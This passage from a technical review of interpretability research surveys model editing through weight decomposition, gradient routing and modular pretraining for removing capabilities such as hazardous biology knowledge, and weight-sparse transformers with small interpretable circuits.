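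For that test, they used the prompt "The opposite of up is" and a unit called c205 in the layer 8 MLP block. They added a rank-one update to the original matrix. The update uses c205's read vector to detect the prompt and writes along the "down"-minus-"left" direction. At the strongest setting they report, the logit difference between "down" and "left" rose by 0.216, which makes "down" about 24% more probable relative to "left". The edit barely changed the model's output on seven unrelated factual prompts, with a mean KL divergence of 0.00004.

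For similar gains, the c205 edit had smaller side effects than a trained rank-4 adapter or an edit through a random unit. It did worse than a rank-one edit whose read vector was the matrix's input on the target prompt. Yan and colleagues expected this and treat that edit as an upper limit. But an editor normally has the target prompt and can record this input, much as ROME does, so decomposing the matrix wasn't necessary here. A unit's read vector might work better on rewordings of the prompt, but a test with one target prompt can't show this.

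#### Rewriting emoticons

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split an entire small model, with four layers and 67 million weights, into pieces. They trained the pieces to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Removing any combination of the other pieces should leave the output unchanged, and an adversarial search during training looks for combinations that change it.

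Six pieces in one MLP matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. Changing the write vector of one piece so that it strongly promoted the letter "o" turned emoticons into surprised faces. The other five pieces were unchanged, so this edit also seems to work by outweighing other contributions.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues also trained low-rank updates to the same matrix. With 10 examples, the trained update disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. Manual editing may therefore be most useful when labelled examples are scarce. They say they deliberately chose an easy case, because the model seemed to have a few pieces used only for emoticons.

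#### What decomposition leaves distributed

Some pieces of the attention matrices spanned several heads, so this method can turn a computation shared between heads into a single unit. But each piece belongs to one matrix, so a behaviour that spans several layers still needs several pieces. To close an angle bracket, for example, the model relied on pieces in layers 2 and 3. Removing one lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 55% to 16%, removing the other lowered it to 24%, and removing both lowered it to 5%.

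The full circuit was much larger. Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of 14 pieces that predicted the bracket correctly when they removed the other pieces in the ordinary way, but failed completely when an adversarial search chose how much of each remaining piece to remove. Across the whole model, 20 steps of adversarial search changed the predictions moderately, with a KL divergence of 0.83, but after 320 steps the divergence was 40.2. Pieces that seem irrelevant to a behaviour can therefore affect it in some combinations.

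Reading a unit's function from its weights is also risky. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer model in which the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection can therefore only make predictions worse, though other components usually outweigh its effect. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength, so someone editing a model can't assume that the strongest ones produce the behaviour.

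Two papers from September 2026 measure the side effects of such edits more systematically. *Through the Looking Glass* predicts from a component's weights which tokens it should affect. In 97% of cases, its edits changed those tokens without changing other components' tokens. *Weights Read and Write Features* divides an edit's precision by that of an edit to random components. A ratio near 1 would mean that choosing the components hadn't helped.

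### Confining a capability during training

Design choices such as grouped query attention may concentrate some behaviours by accident, but developers can also do this deliberately. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, controls which examples change which weights. It multiplies parts of the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the weights, by a mask that depends on the example:

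routed gradient = mask × ordinary gradient

A mask of 1 lets the update through, and a mask of 0 blocks it. To make a capability removable, Cloud and colleagues follow three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch. On selected tokens from the unwanted subject, let the extra neurons learn normally, but reduce or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
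3. **Ablate.** Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

One test of routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the unwanted subject. When some of those stories were unlabelled, routing removed the subject better than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. However, the model also became worse at other stories, and this decline grew with the amount of text routed.

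In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the deletion was not selective at first. After a short repair on ordinary text and retraining on two hazardous examples, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

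#### Why unlabelled examples can go to the right place

Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing works with incomplete labels because of an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples train the designated neurons to handle a subject. These neurons also run on unlabelled examples of that subject and already predict part of the text, so the other neurons have less to learn.

For example, when only the token "California" was routed to one coordinate of the residual stream, that coordinate also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". A filter that removed only texts containing "California" would still have let the model learn about the rest of the state from other texts.

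#### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to do less damage to other abilities. In every layer, they reserve a few MLP neurons and an attention head for the unwanted subject. What happens next depends on how the training text is labelled:

| Text | While predicting | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | The whole model runs | Only the reserved ones |
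| Labelled as something else | The reserved part is off | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | The whole model runs | All |

After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero. The capability may still span every layer, but they know in advance which weights to delete. Turning off the reserved weights while training on other subjects also teaches the rest of the model to work without them. Unlike the original method, this one blocks weight updates but not the signals that pass back through the network, so the weights that do change receive normal gradients.

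In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model left after the removal had learned only as much from those tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. This leakage was smaller in larger models, but the models tested had only 8 to 64 million weights.

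In the largest experiment, the researchers used selective masking to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with models trained without biology articles, and with models trained on a stricter filter that also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. Selective masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter, and kept more knowledge of the related subjects than the stricter one. It made the model slightly worse at general subjects, equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training compute.

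The removal was also hard to reverse. When the researchers retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text, the models trained with selective masking and strict filtering each took 350 steps to return to the normal level of biology. A model that had biology removed after training, using a method called RMU, took 50 steps. Some of the masked model's resistance may reflect its slightly worse general ability. In a comparison that corrected for this, its later progress matched that of a model trained with the weaker filter.

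#### Several removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several capabilities that a developer can switch on and off separately. Each MLP block gains a small module for each restricted subject, and its output is

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a restricted subject always updates its own module, and updates the rest of the model only some of the time. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the model works with or without it.

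The score for what remains of a capability is the fraction of ordinary training that would produce the same prediction error. In a small model trained on stories, capabilities that stayed switched on scored 0.95 on average. One switched-off topic, stories about deadlines, scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen those stories. Both scores are far above zero because much of what helps a model predict deadline stories can be learned from other stories. Even removing all the data on a subject doesn't make a model ignorant of it if the model can learn much of it from other data.

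An 800-million-weight model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module held up against retraining about as well as data filtering did, and much better than removing the capability after training. The retraining used only about 500,000 tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the capability. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had a greater effect in larger models, and the harm to other abilities stayed small.

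All of this requires control over the original training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) instead adds adapters to a finished model, freezes the original weights and routes unwanted behaviour into an adapter. The experiments used models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Removing an adapter can undo something the model learned during the new training, but it can't remove what the frozen weights already contained.

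### Training with most weights at zero

Gradient routing requires developers to decide in advance which capability they may want to remove. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead try to make all of a model's circuits smaller. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number they keep, until as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so training is less likely to spread a computation over many neurons.

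They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a fixed limit. When sparse and ordinary models had equal general ability, the circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections.

The quotation mark circuit has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone editing the model could check most of their other uses by hand.

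Gao and colleagues tested the circuits with mean ablation. The models could still do the tasks when everything outside the circuit was ablated, but did much worse when only the circuit was ablated. The second result suggests that these circuits had no strong backups, since backups would have limited the drop in performance.

However, sparse weights don't guarantee this result. Yan and colleagues trained their own weight-sparse model on ordinary text, and removing the circuit they found for the Mary and John sentences did almost no damage or even helped. The model may have had substitutes for that circuit, or the method of ranking its parts may have missed the important ones.

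Individual weights are also easier to explain in sparse models, but most remain unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then tested the rule on new text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

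The main drawback of weight-sparse models is their inefficiency. Yan and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models with similar ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. According to the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is still difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

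Gao and colleagues have a preliminary way to apply the method to a finished model. They train a sparse model alongside it, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two models at every layer. A researcher could then look for a behaviour in the sparse model and use the bridges to change it in the original. This would work only to the extent that both models perform the behaviour in the same way, which the training encourages but can't guarantee.
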